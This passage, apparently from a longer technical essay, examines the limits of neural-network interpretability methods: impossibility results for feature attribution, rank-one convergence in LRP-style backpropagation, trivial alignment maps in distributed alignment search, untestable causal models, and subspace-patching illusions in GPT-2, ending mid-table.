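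The result also concerns the worst case. It rules out a guarantee, but it doesn't establish how often a trained network resembles B near the inputs people care about. A researcher with independent evidence that a network behaves smoothly between baseline and input could still learn something from the scores.

Integrated gradients meets both conditions. SHAP meets them only in its *marginal* version, which replaces absent features independently of the present ones. The version that infers absent features from the present ones can assign importance to a feature the model ignores, in which case the argument can't be extended from one feature to many.

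The plain gradient, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input) and LIME fall outside the theorem. On the three models the gradient is 1, −1 and 0, so it gets the local behaviour right where every complete method fails. The theorem doesn't show that the gradient is safer, though, because a method that returned random numbers would also fall outside it, being neither complete nor linear. The gradient describes only an infinitesimal neighbourhood. If the output is rising at exactly 1 and then drops, the gradient is positive even though the output at 1.1 is lower. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME also often failed in the experiments of Bilodeau and colleagues.

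"Impossibility theorems for feature attribution" recommends deciding exactly what you want to know and then querying the model. For A, B and C, this takes two evaluations, at 1 and 1.1. Questions about many features or a whole region require a sample of inputs, which can take a lot of compute with a large model. But this simple approach can outperform more complicated attribution methods.

### The theorem in later work

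The theorem's conditions refer only to a method's scores, so it applies to any method whose scores are complete and linear, including methods invented after 2024. A new algorithm for computing the scores, or a better justification for them, doesn't change this. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) also argues formally that the standard axioms, including completeness and linearity, tend to produce similar attributions.

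The methods remain popular. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, a survey from July 2026, notes that a large portion of the attribution literature is based on Shapley values, and lists misleading importance scores among their known limitations. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* reports that marginal SHAP is the currently recommended default for tabular data, and that researchers in biomedicine prefer methods that satisfy completeness exactly. That preference makes sense for dividing up a prediction, but it selects methods that meet one of the theorem's two conditions, which is a concern for anyone who wants to know what would happen if a feature changed.

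Some later papers cite the result without its conditions. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) describes it as a proof that completeness and linearity "cannot coexist", but integrated gradients has both properties. The introduction to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes it as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements, and infers that disagreement between methods is unavoidable. That description would extend the criticism to the plain gradient, which the proof doesn't cover. The inference doesn't follow either, because two complete and linear methods could agree perfectly and both be useless for the question at hand.

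Caraker and colleagues also prove a theorem of their own, for cases where two features are so strongly correlated that training can produce equally good models that rely mainly on one or mainly on the other. In these cases, no ranking of the features can be faithful, stable and complete. A faithful ranking puts the feature that the model mainly relies on first, a stable ranking stays the same when someone retrains the model, and a complete ranking has no ties. "Complete" here does not mean that scores add up. They checked the proof in Lean, a proof-checking language, and found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets.

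This result doesn't require linearity or scores that sum to a particular value, so it can apply to gradient-based rankings as well as SHAP. Switching to the version of SHAP that infers absent features doesn't avoid it either, if the correlated features have equal causal effects. Averaging the scores over many separately trained models and reporting ties does avoid it, but means no longer ranking every feature. The averaged scores are still complete and linear in the sense of Bilodeau and colleagues, so averaging doesn't avoid their theorem.

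### When later layers stop mattering

In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) studied a failure caused by how some methods compute attributions. *Modified backpropagation* methods such as LRP pass the network's score for a class (e.g. "cat") back to the pixels as *relevance*, using different rules from the gradient calculation.

One common choice, the *z⁺-rule*, passes relevance back only along positive contributions. If three inputs contribute 3, 1 and −2 to a neuron, they receive three-quarters, one-quarter and none of its relevance. Deep Taylor decomposition, excitation backpropagation and the LRP-α1β0 version of LRP all use this rule.

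We can write each layer's rule as a matrix, and the z⁺-rule never produces a negative entry. The final map is

$$Z_1Z_2\cdots Z_n\,v$$

where $Z_1$ belongs to the layer nearest the input, $Z_n$ to the last layer, and $v$ picks out the class we want to explain. Multiplying many non-negative matrices tends to produce a matrix whose columns are all nearly parallel. The simplest illustration uses the same matrix at every layer:

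$$A=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad A^2=\begin{pmatrix}5&3\\3&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad A^3=\begin{pmatrix}13&8\\8&5\end{pmatrix}$$

Dividing the top entry of each column by the bottom entry gives 2 and 1 for $A$. The ratios are about 1.67 and 1.5 for $A^2$, and 1.625 and 1.6 for $A^3$. If the later layers send back (1, 0) for "cat" and (0, 1) for "dog", which have nothing in common, three multiplications by $A$ turn them into (13, 8) and (8, 5). Software rescales the maps before displaying them, after which both show about 62% of the relevance on the first pixel and 38% on the second.

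This happens because each new column mixes the old columns in nonnegative amounts, so it must lie between them. The range of possible directions shrinks at every step. A matrix whose columns are exactly parallel has *rank one*, and multiplying it by any vector gives a result along the same line. The later layers can then change only the size or sign of the map, even though they determine which class the network predicts.

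A matrix with negative entries can avoid this, but doesn't always. The cube of $\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$ is $\begin{pmatrix}-2&-2\\2&-2\end{pmatrix}$, whose columns are still at right angles. But if we make the two off-diagonal entries of $A$ negative, its cube has columns (13, −8) and (−8, 5), which point in nearly opposite directions.

Sixt and colleagues proved that an infinite product of non-negative matrices converges to rank one if the matrices converge to a limit that has no zero column and no two orthogonal columns. These exclusions matter for image networks because a convolutional layer that processes each location separately never mixes relevance from different locations, so the convergence happens only within each location. Real networks have finitely many layers, so they also measured how close the product gets to rank one in practice.

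### What they measured

They tested a small six-layer network and two standard image classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, on 200 images. At a chosen layer, they replaced the relevance with random vectors, passed these back towards the input using each method's rules, and measured the cosine similarity of the results. A similarity of 1 means the resulting vectors point in the same direction, regardless of the directions they started with.

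| Method | What happened to the random vectors |
|---|---|
| LRP-α1β0 (positive contributions only) | converged, among the fastest |
| LRP-α2β1 (positive contributions count double, negative ones subtracted) | converged |
| LRP-α5β4 (both weighted more heavily) | converged less strongly on VGG-16, with noisy maps |
| LRP-z (all contributions, signs kept) | did not converge |
| PatternAttribution | converged, more slowly |
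| DeepLIFT | did not converge |
| DeepLIFT with positive and negative relevance kept apart | converged, among the fastest |

The methods that converged reached a similarity of at least 0.99. Even in the six-layer network, the median for LRP-α1β0 was above 0.999999. When Sixt and colleagues asked for an explanation of a random class instead of the correct one, the converging methods produced almost the same picture. On a photograph of a cat and a dog, LRP-α1β0 gave nearly identical maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel". The researchers suggest that few people had noticed this because the usual test images contain only one kind of object.

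Whether LRP has this fault depends on the variant. LRP-z matches gradient-times-input in ReLU networks, and the gradient doesn't converge. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* marks LRP as passing the test with randomised weights, but the evidence it lists is for LRP-ε, a close relative of LRP-z, so it doesn't show that LRP-α1β0 passes.

Some repairs improve the maps but do not stop the convergence that causes the problem. One uses LRP-z in the final dense layers and an α-β rule in the convolutional layers. On VGG-16, the maps then respond to the later layers, but mostly by making some regions stronger or weaker, because convergence begins as soon as the α-β rule is applied. Another method subtracts the map for all other classes from the map for the chosen class, which only makes the small remaining difference visible.

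### Why DeepLIFT escaped

DeepLIFT also modifies backpropagation, so it looks like an obvious candidate for the same criticism. It keeps separate accounts of positive and negative relevance, but lets them mix at each linear layer. Positive relevance $r^+$ passes back through positive weights $W^+$, and negative relevance $r^-$ passes back through negative weights $W^-$, where the product is positive. Leaving out a mask that selects the relevant neurons, the rule is

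$$r^{+}_{\text{earlier}}=(W^{+})^{T}r^{+}_{\text{later}}+(W^{-})^{T}r^{-}_{\text{later}}$$

with a similar rule for $r^-$. Relevance can therefore change accounts on its way back, and the calculation is no longer a single chain of non-negative matrices.

To check that the mixing was responsible, Sixt and colleagues removed the second term and the corresponding term in the rule for $r^-$, which leaves two separate chains. The theory predicts that both will converge, and the altered DeepLIFT did converge, although numerical errors spoiled the measurement in the first layers of ResNet-50. This is better evidence for the role of mixing than DeepLIFT's good result alone, which could have come from any of its differences from the other methods.

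The rank-one theorem doesn't apply to guided backpropagation, which sets negative values to zero as it passes the gradient back, so the calculation isn't a fixed product of matrices. Guided backpropagation still fails in much the same way, but the failure needs a separate explanation. Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, propose a single mechanism for guided backpropagation, LRP-α1β0, deep Taylor decomposition and RectGrad. All four discard terms that would make the map look less like the input. In a ReLU network, the weight vectors of active neurons all have a positive component along the input. If a method adds up many of these vectors and discards the negative terms, the components perpendicular to the input tend to cancel, leaving something close to the input.

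Zheng and colleagues proved this for networks with one hidden layer, random weights and many neurons. Their account covers more methods than the rank-one theorem does, but their proof covers a much narrower set of networks. For deeper trained networks, they rely on experiments. They still consider the maps useful for showing the input information that goes into a decision. Sixt and colleagues also allow that the fault may not matter in some applications where local low-level features are enough, such as finding signs of Alzheimer's disease in brain scans. The criticism applies most clearly when someone uses a map to explain why the network chose one class over another.

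### An axiom and a mechanism

To apply the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues to a new method, we need to know which rules its scores obey. To apply the rank-one argument, we need to know how the method handles signs at each layer, and the answer can change with one term or one setting. Here is how both criticisms apply to some familiar methods, with the information about axioms taken from *Local Additive Feature Attribution*:

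| Method | Complete and linear? | Loses the influence of later layers? |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, marginal SHAP | yes | no |
| DeepLIFT | yes | no |
| LRP-α1β0 | yes, but can credit features the model ignores | yes |
| Plain gradient | linear only | no |
| Guided backpropagation | neither | yes, by a different mechanism |

The exception for LRP matters because extending the argument from one feature to many relies on ignored features scoring zero. For DeepLIFT, completeness alone gives models A, B and C the same score of 1. Someone who chooses DeepLIFT because it did well in the tests of Sixt and colleagues has good reason to think that its maps depend on the whole network, but still can't tell from a feature's positive score whether raising the feature would raise the output.

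## The theorem about unrestricted alignment maps

Sutter and colleagues proved that some alignment map will match practically any network to practically any algorithm. A high score is therefore no evidence about a network if the researcher was free to choose any map. The idea behind the proof is older than causal abstraction, and it was first a problem for probes.

### What a powerful probe can always find

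Suppose that a layer produces different activations for every input. The activations then determine the input, and the input determines any property we might want to probe for. If $f$ is the part of the network up to that layer, $\mathbf{h}=f(x)$ is the activations and $g(x)$ is the property, a powerful enough probe can compute

$$g(f^{-1}(\mathbf{h}))$$

To predict a word's part of speech, for example, the probe could identify which sentence produced the activations and then do the grammatical analysis itself. This would work even on an untrained network, as long as the layer kept different sentences distinct. Tiago Pimentel and colleagues made this argument in a 2020 paper on probing for linguistic structure. So the success of a powerful probe is little evidence of what the network has computed, let alone what it uses.

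A linear probe can compute far less on its own, so its success is more informative. But we need a reason to think that the network stores the property in a form that a linear probe can read. Researchers tried several ways around this, such as running control tasks to see how much a probe can memorise, plotting its accuracy against its complexity, and favouring probes that allow a short description of the data. Sutter and colleagues think none of these settled the debate.

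In distributed alignment search (DAS) and similar methods, each patch goes through an alignment map, and a powerful map can perform the computation we hoped to find in the network. Probes have a similar problem, because a probe can work out the grammar itself without affecting the network. Causal abstraction methods like DAS seemed to avoid this problem because their interventions have to change the output through the network's own later layers.

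### The five assumptions

The theorem applies to any algorithm and any network that meet five assumptions. Each layer of the network then has an invertible map under which every swap has exactly the effect the algorithm predicts, so interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is perfect. The swapped values must be ones the network produces on real inputs, possibly after earlier swaps.

| Assumption | Why the proof needs it | When it holds |
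|---|---|---|
| The inputs are countable, meaning that we could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on | There must be fewer swaps than available activations | Text and digital images, but not inputs that can be any real number |
| No layer gives two inputs the same activations | The map has to recover the input | Almost certain for untrained transformers, if we ignore rounding |
| At every layer, some activations make each possible output the clear winner | The map needs somewhere to send each swap | Can fail in theory for models with large vocabularies, but rarely seems to in practice |
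| The network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with a neuron to spare in each layer | The variables need room | Most reasonable algorithms and large networks |
| The network solves the task | The output must be right when nobody intervenes | Trained networks that have learned the task |

The second assumption requires only that different inputs leave some difference in the activations, however small. This can hold even though later layers may ignore some information. Sutter and colleagues ran 1,280,000 random inputs through a small trained network, repeated this with ten random seeds, and never found two inputs with the same activations.

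### How the proof works

For example, in the patching test from the equality puzzle, the base input was (A, B, C, D) and the source input was (A, A, B, B), and the correct answer to both is True. We number the base 1 and the source 2. The map then labels each input's activations with two coordinates, both equal to the input's number, so the base becomes (1, 1) and the source becomes (2, 2). We declare that the first coordinate holds the algorithm's variable and leave the second spare.

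Copying the first coordinate from the source into the base gives (2, 1). No ordinary input has this label, because its two coordinates differ, so we can let it stand for whichever activations make the algorithm look right.

| Algorithm being tested | Effect of the swap in the algorithm | Predicted output | Activations we assign to (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stores whether a = b | "a = b" changes from False to True | False | unused ones that lead to False |
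| Stores the first object | none, since both inputs start with A | True | unused ones that lead to True |

The same network passes the test for both algorithms, although they make opposite predictions.

The full proof does this for every swap, layer by layer. A label with mismatched coordinates identifies both inputs, so we can work out the algorithm's answer from it. We also need enough unused activations. Neural networks are continuous, so if one point in activation space leads clearly to False, so does every point in some small region around it. That region contains uncountably many points, while a countable set of inputs allows only countably many swaps. We can therefore give each label its own activations, which keeps the map invertible.

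The result is a lookup table of the algorithm's answers. To build it, we'd have to run the algorithm on every possible swap and know how the later layers respond to any activations. Sutter and colleagues describe this as extreme overfitting.

The construction also shows why a map might score well on a network that can't do the task. The fifth assumption matters when nobody intervenes, or when someone copies an input's values into itself, because the network's own answer is then unchanged. Any swap between different inputs gives a mismatched label, which we can assign any answer. IIA measures the outcome of swaps, so the network's own mistakes don't necessarily lower it.

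### What trained maps can do

The theorem shows that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from a limited number of examples or that a learned map would work on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues tested both by training increasingly flexible maps, each corresponding to a hypothesis about how networks store information.

Using the identity map means leaving the activations unchanged and searching for the best neurons to swap, which assumes that individual neurons hold meaningful information (the *privileged bases hypothesis*). Using an orthogonal matrix, which is a rotation possibly combined with a reflection, assumes that information lies in flat subspaces (the *linear representation hypothesis*). A reversible residual network, or *RevNet*, is a neural network whose input can always be recovered from its output. It can bend and fold the space of activations, so it allows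 for information in subspaces of any shape (the *non-linear representation hypothesis*).

The experiment on the equality puzzle used a network with three layers of 16 neurons that solved the task almost perfectly. With linear maps, IIA for the algorithms that store "a = b", alone or together with "c = d", fell substantially in the third layer, as in the original DAS experiments. With a ten-layer RevNet as the map, IIA was nearly perfect in every layer. The apparent location of a variable therefore depended on the map, so the drop with linear maps is not enough to conclude that the network no longer holds these variables by the third layer.

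RevNets also reached an IIA of over 0.8 on untrained networks in the best of five runs, where guessing would give about 0.5. The theorem doesn't cover this experiment, because the objects in the puzzle are lists of real numbers, which aren't countable, and the untrained networks don't solve the task. The experiment shows that a learned map of moderate size can supply a good part of an algorithm by itself.

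For one algorithm, in which the network is hypothesized to store the identity of the first object, IIA stayed around 0.5 with all three kinds of map, even though the theorem suggests that some map would work. When the researchers trained the RevNet on only 1,000 examples, IIA reached over 0.99 on those same examples, but with 1,280,000 examples it couldn't get above 0.55 even on the training data. They think the RevNet was too small. The information about the first object is still in the network, but it is very hard to extract. In the third layer, the closest inputs with the same answer were about 0.0003 apart, compared with 0.09 for inputs with different answers.

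The most telling experiment used networks whose algorithm the researchers had chosen. The task was to decide whether "(p and q) or (q and r)" is true, where p, q and r each state that two objects are equal. One algorithm works out both "and"s and then combines them with "or". The other works out "p or r" and then checks q. They always give the same answer but store different intermediate variables. Sutter and colleagues trained one network to store the first algorithm's variables in its second layer and another to store the second algorithm's variables, then tested each network for both algorithms.

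| The network was trained to store | Hypothesis tested | IIA with a linear map | IIA with a RevNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| "p and q", "q and r" | the same variables | perfect | almost perfect |
| "p and q", "q and r" | "p or r", q | about 0.75 | almost perfect |
| "p or r", q | the same variables | perfect | perfect |
| "p or r", q | "p and q", "q and r" | about 0.65 | perfect |

Linear maps identified the right algorithm both times, but RevNets did not distinguish between the two algorithms. An untrained network contains no algorithm for the task, so a high score there could in principle be a quirk of random weights. Here the network solved the task in a definite way, yet a different algorithm scored just as high under the flexible map.

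### Names and language models

The other main test used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The models had to complete sentences in which two people appear and one gives something to the other. If Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it away, the next word should be "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second, and uses it to choose the other name.

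Only the two larger models learned the task. But with RevNets, Sutter and colleagues found near-perfect alignments for untrained models of all four sizes. For the two smaller models, alignment scores were lower after full training than before it. The researchers suggest that late in training the activations of small models bunch together along a few directions, which makes the information harder for the map to extract.

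They also tracked the largest model through training, and it began to get the names right at around step 3,000. An eight-layer RevNet scored near-perfectly at every stage, including before the model's training started. RevNets with one or two layers reached perfect scores only later, and linear maps came close only by the end, roughly in step with the model's accuracy.

When the researchers repeated the experiment with five differently seeded versions of the model, they failed to find an alignment for one of them, which they attributed to poor training of the map. Some maps also showed no progress for thousands of steps and then improved suddenly. A low score with a flexible map is therefore weak evidence that no good map exists.

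In the original experiment, the test sentences were new but reused names from the training sentences. When Sutter and colleagues tested the maps on names that had not appeared in training, they could no longer find an alignment for the untrained model, even with a RevNet. The fully trained model still gave perfect scores with a RevNet and fairly high ones with a linear map. The maps for the untrained model had apparently memorized something about particular names.

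### Which related methods the theorem reaches

The theorem assumes that we can send each swap wherever we like, and this assumption separates DAS from related methods. The other assumptions are mostly about the network, so changing the method doesn't affect them.

The theorem doesn't apply to *plain patching*, because the researcher copies neurons as they are and chooses only which ones to copy. A layer of 16 neurons has 65,536 possible groups, so a search could still find a group that fits the wrong algorithm by luck. To extend the criticism to plain patching, someone would have to show that this happens often on held-out tests. In the equality experiments, neuron searches generally gave the lowest scores of the three kinds of map, so the more obvious risk is that they miss a correct algorithm.

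*DAS with a rotation* can meet all five assumptions and still escape the theorem. If $P$ is the projection onto the chosen subspace, every swap produces

$$\mathbf{h}'=P\,\mathbf{h}_{\text{source}}+(I-P)\,\mathbf{h}_{\text{base}}$$

Once we have chosen $P$, this formula fixes the result for every pair of inputs, so we can't adjust one swap without affecting the others. This is a severe restriction when there are many test pairs and few neurons. It is weaker in large models, since choosing a 384-dimensional subspace of a 768-dimensional layer means setting 147,456 numbers. To extend the criticism to rotations, we would need evidence that they reach high scores for algorithms the network doesn't use. The scores of 0.65 and 0.75 above are better than chance but much too low to show this. However, Sutter and colleagues also note that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy,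 which suggests that they too can learn part of a task. The spurious features in *Parasite Features* do arise under linear maps, but the argument there is different.

The theorem is aimed at DAS with a non-linear map, although no real map is unrestricted. The RevNet that failed on the first-object algorithm shows that a map of a given size may be unable to fit every algorithm. But using a small non-linear map isn't enough to dismiss the criticism, because quite small ones fitted the wrong algorithm in the experiments. A researcher who uses one would need to show that the same map fails on a network known to use a different algorithm, or on an untrained network.

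The argument about $g(f^{-1}(\mathbf{h}))$ applies to any sufficiently powerful *probe* and needs only one of the theorem's assumptions, that layers keep inputs distinct. It doesn't need countable inputs, reachable outputs or a network that solves the task, because a probe never has to produce an output through the later layers. To extend the argument to linear probes, one would have to show that a straight boundary can separate whatever property we choose. This is true when there are few examples. In a 768-dimensional layer, a linear probe can fit any labelling of up to 769 points, unless the points lie in some special arrangement. This doesn't show that it can fit arbitrary labels on far more points or on new ones.

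*Model stitching* compares two networks by joining the early layers of network A to the later layers of network B through a small trained layer and measuring how well the combination does the task. Good performance suggests that B can use A's activations, and therefore that the two networks represent inputs similarly. Stitching involves no algorithm or swap, so the theorem doesn't apply directly, but the stitching layer is a learned map and a simpler version of the proof works. An unrestricted stitching layer can recover the input from A's activations, work out the correct answer (say, "cat"), and pass B a set of activations chosen in advance to produce that answer.

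The argument requires only that network A keeps inputs distinct and that network B can produce every answer. Neither network has to be trained, and the stitching layer doesn't have to be invertible. The argument fails for a linear stitching layer, because such a layer generally can't solve the task by itself. To extend the criticism to stitching as people use it, a critic would have to show that the stitching layers they use perform well when A is untrained.

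### Restricting the map to linear ones

A rotation blocks the construction in the proof, and Sutter and colleagues advise using linear maps when there is reason to believe that the network stores the relevant information linearly. Their own results seem to support this advice, since linear maps distinguished the two logic algorithms and, in the language model, followed its real performance. But Sutter and colleagues admit that they can't turn this intuition into a formal argument for the linear hypothesis. DAS with a rotation can't easily test the hypothesis either, since the method relies on it from the start. They call the resulting problem the *non-linear representation dilemma*, because the analysis may be uninformative without the restriction, but we may miss whatever the network stores in some other way if we impose it.

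In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) give a practical reason for preferring linear maps. If a linear map can read out some information, later parts of the system can probably read it out easily too. Neuroscientists rely on the same reasoning when they use linear regression to match brain recordings to computational models. This rule of thumb has exceptions. Róbert Csordás and colleagues trained small recurrent networks to repeat sequences of symbols, and found that the networks stored each symbol's identity in the direction of a vector and its position in the vector's size. If the same symbol appears twice, both copies lie along a single line, so no rotation can separate them.

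It is less clear how serious such exceptions are for language models. Sutter and colleagues cite a finding by Joshua Engels and colleagues, that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, as an example of non-linear storage. Geiger and colleagues cite the same work for features that are linear but need more than one dimension, and they knew of no pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable non-linearly. Although a circle is curved, it lies in a flat plane, which a rotation can isolate so that one day can be swapped for another. This kind of example is therefore not much of a problem for DAS as long as the researcher allows the variable at least two dimensions.

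A variable might also change form during training. In one of the logic experiments, the linear score for the two-"and"s algorithm rose in the later layers and then fell, while RevNet scores stayed nearly perfect. Sutter and colleagues suggest that the network may first have stored the variables in a simple form and later in a more complicated one. If so, someone who checked the finished network with a rotation would wrongly conclude that it had dropped the algorithm. But a RevNet would have scored well whether or not the network had kept the algorithm, so its score can't confirm this explanation.

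### Requiring the map to work on new inputs

The result with unfamiliar names suggests another remedy: allow flexible maps but require them to generalise. A map that acts as a lookup table would not meet this requirement, because it has no entries for new inputs. Testing on unfamiliar names separated the trained language model from the untrained one, which the ordinary test had failed to do.

Testing a map on new inputs may not be enough in other settings. In the equality and logic tasks, every object is a list of four random numbers, so nearly every test already used objects that the map was not trained on. RevNets still scored over 0.8 on untrained networks and matched the wrong algorithm. A map can apparently learn a general rule for comparing lists of numbers, and that rule also works on new lists. Names are harder because, in an untrained model, the activations for one name need not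 resemble those for another. Whether generalisation is a demanding test therefore depends on how different the new inputs are, and a researcher who relies on it should check that the same map fails on an untrained network with the same train-test split.

### Which maps help to explain a network

The philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle raised a similar problem decades ago. They argued that if a physical system runs a program whenever some mapping links its states to the program's states, then almost any object runs almost any program. Geiger and colleagues treat the new theorem as a stronger version of this *triviality argument* because it holds even when the mapping has to respect cause and effect. On their account, a network implements an algorithm only relative to a class of allowed maps. They accept that if every map is allowed, every network meeting the theorem's assumptions implements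 every algorithm.

They think an alignment map that passes every test is still useful, because it shows how to control the network in terms of the algorithm's variables. For some purposes that is all we want, but the map may not explain how the network works. They illustrate the difference with a small circuit for the equality puzzle. One part computes whether a = b. Another computes the final answer from all four objects in a single step, and the output copies it. The circuit never computes whether c = d, but c = d is true exactly when the two parts agree, so an allowed re-description can treat "the two parts agree" as the variable "c = d".

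The interventions that go with this re-description are odd. To set "a = b" to False while leaving "c = d" alone, we have to change the first part and also replace the rule in the second part with one that returns True when c and d differ. The prediction comes out right, but only because we rewired the circuit to make it so. Many people would say that the circuit doesn't really use the two-step algorithm, and Geiger and colleagues attribute that reaction to our expectations about good explanations.

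Geiger and colleagues argue that we usually want to explain more than the behaviour we have already seen. Suppose a child can solve the puzzle with shapes and faces. If she compares each pair and then compares the results, we'd expect her to manage with up and down arrows too, once she can tell them apart. An explanation is useful if it supports predictions like this one, and a map that has little to do with how the system normally works is unlikely to. They cite work by Jing Huang and colleagues in which variables located with linear maps helped predict how a model would behave on altered versions of a task, such as a question about prices in a different currency. That is better support for linear maps than the intuition that they are more trustworthy, though it comes from particular tasks. Geiger and colleagues expect the right restriction to differ between tasks and kinds of system.

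Their reply only slightly weakens the criticism. When a paper reports that a network uses some algorithm, readers normally take it as an explanation, but on this account a high IIA with an unrestricted map doesn't provide one. Geiger and colleagues also overstate how hard the trivial maps are to find. They report that multi-layered reversible networks couldn't learn them, which is true of the first-object algorithm but not of the other algorithms or the language models.

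### Tests that cannot fail

To test a causal model's predictions about interventions, we have to decide which actions count as which interventions. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) shows how this decision can make a test worthless. In the paper's opening dialogue, Omar has measured two quantities, A and B, and Sofia is sure that A causes B. She predicts that if Omar sets B to 5, A will keep its usual distribution. When he does, A's distribution changes, and Sofia objects that he must have intervened on A as well. Omar keeps trying until the data match her prediction, and she declares that she was right. Even if B caused A, she could have explained away every mismatch the same way.

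Sofia's rule is that an action counts as an intervention only if it has the effect that her model predicts. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that under this rule, every model that fits the ordinary observations also passes every experiment. They then show that the rule is surprisingly hard to avoid, because it follows from four requirements that each sound reasonable:

- An action that produces exactly the predicted result of an intervention counts as that intervention.
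- No action counts as two interventions with different predicted results.
- Whether an action counts as an intervention doesn't depend on which other interventions we are considering.
- An action that creates new dependencies between the variables doesn't count as an intervention.

Suppose some action changes the data and counts as intervention $d$. The action creates no new dependencies, so we can adjust enough of the model's mechanisms to construct an intervention $b$ whose predicted result is exactly what happened. The action then counts as $b$ too, but it can count as both only if they have the same predicted result. What happened must therefore also match the prediction for $d$, so no action that counts as $d$ can contradict the model.

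To make a model testable, we have to give up one of the requirements. Jørgensen and colleagues use cholesterol as an example. In their simplified version, total cholesterol is the sum of two kinds, LDL and HDL. Each unit of LDL raises a heart disease score by 2, and each unit of HDL lowers it by 1. Someone with data only on total cholesterol and heart disease would estimate that each unit of the total raises the score by 0.5. If raising LDL by one unit counts as raising total cholesterol by one unit, the score goes up by 2 instead of 0.5, so the model is wrong. Under Sofia's rule, we would conclude that this wasn't a proper intervention on total cholesterol.

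Training an alignment map is much like following Sofia's rule. The map determines which change to the activations counts as setting the algorithm's variable, and training selects the map whose results match the algorithm's predictions. An unrestricted map is guaranteed to match perfectly if we score it only on the swaps we trained it on, but the match can fail when we fix the map and try it on new inputs, as it did for the untrained language model with unfamiliar names. Restricting the map to rotations also helps, because it rules out some readings of "setting the variable" before we see any results.

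A natural compromise is to allow any map but prefer simple ones, as researchers once traded a probe's accuracy against its complexity. Jørgensen and colleagues consider a similar rule for actions, which counts only the simplest way of carrying out an intervention. They show that whether a causal model's prediction is correct can depend on how simplicity is measured. In their example, a figure can walk to one of three places on the left or three on the right. Two of the places on the left give a reward and one gives a penalty, so the causal model predicts that going left gives a reward two-thirds of the time. If the simplest action is the least specific one, the figure picks a place on the left at random and the prediction is correct. If the simplest action is the shortest walk, the figure always goes to the nearest place on the left, which gives the penalty, and the prediction fails.

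They conclude that the measure of complexity has to come from outside the model under test. For alignment maps, the layers in a RevNet are easy to count, but nobody has shown that a map with fewer layers is closer to how a network stores its variables.

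## The dispute over illusions in subspace patching

When distributed alignment search (DAS) is restricted to rotations, a single formula determines the result of every swap, which rules out the lookup table in the proof by Sutter and colleagues. But a patch that follows this formula can still mislead by sending a signal through a pathway that the network does not normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) called this an interpretability illusion in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* The developers of DAS replied that the proposed test for illusions also rejects a direction that everyone in the dispute had treated as sound.

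### How a patch can activate an unused pathway

To patch along a direction, we take a vector $\mathbf{v}$ of length 1 and adjust the base run so that its activation along $\mathbf{v}$ matches the source run:

$$\mathbf{h}'=\mathbf{h}_{\text{base}}+(p_{\text{source}}-p_{\text{base}})\,\mathbf{v},\qquad p=\mathbf{v}^{\top}\mathbf{h}$$

Everything at right angles to $\mathbf{v}$ stays the same.

The patch can work only if the activation along $\mathbf{v}$ differs between the two inputs and moving along $\mathbf{v}$ affects the output. Ideally, both are true because the network uses $\mathbf{v}$ to carry the information. But $\mathbf{v}$ can also get these properties from two unrelated directions. The *disconnected* direction varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The *dormant* direction would affect the output if it changed, but it stays constant on ordinary inputs.

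Makelov and colleagues illustrate this with a network that copies a number. Given x, its three hidden neurons have activations (x, 0, x), and its output weights are (0, 2, 1), so the output is x. Neuron 1 is disconnected, neuron 2 is dormant, and neuron 3 carries x to the output.

Suppose we patch from x = 5 into x = 1 along (1, 1, 0)/√2. The activations along this direction are 5/√2 and 1/√2. Multiplying their difference, 4/√2, by the direction gives (2, 2, 0), so the hidden activations change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5. Neuron 3 still holds 1, even though the patch seems to have replaced the network's stored value of x. The extra 4 came through neuron 2, which is zero on every ordinary input.

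| Patched from x = 5 into x = 1 | Hidden activations | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron 3 | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Neuron 1 | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Neuron 2 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Neurons 1 and 2 together | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

Patching neurons 1 and 2 together has no effect, even though patching one direction that lies between them has the full effect. When we patch both neurons, neuron 2 gets its usual value of zero. When we patch only the direction between them, half of the change in neuron 1 goes into neuron 2. DAS searches for any direction that produces the right outputs, and this direction does so as well as neuron 3.

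### An unused layer in GPT-2

To look for this in a real language model, Makelov and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small a name-completion task like the one Sutter and colleagues later used with Pythia models. The giver's name appears twice in each sentence, and the model should answer with the other name. Kevin Wang and colleagues had already worked out much of how GPT-2 Small does this. Four attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write a signal for whether the repeated name came first or second, and heads in layers 9 to 11 use that signal to copy the other name. The signal travels through the *residual stream*, a running total to which every part of the model adds its output.

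The MLP of layer 8 sits between the two groups of heads. It expands its input into 3,072 neurons, applies a nonlinear function, and compresses the result back to 768 numbers. The compression ignores at least 2,304 dimensions, which make up the *null space* of the output weights and contain many disconnected directions. Wang and colleagues had found that this MLP contributes very little to the task.

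Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find one direction in the MLP and another in the residual stream just after layer 8. They tested both on names, objects, places and a sentence template not used in training. They mainly measured the percentage by which a patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name, in log-odds. At 100% the model has no preference on average, and above that it tends to prefer the wrong name. They also counted how often the patch made the model answer with the wrong name, which here is the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA).

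| Patch | Reduction in preference | IIA |
|---|---|---|
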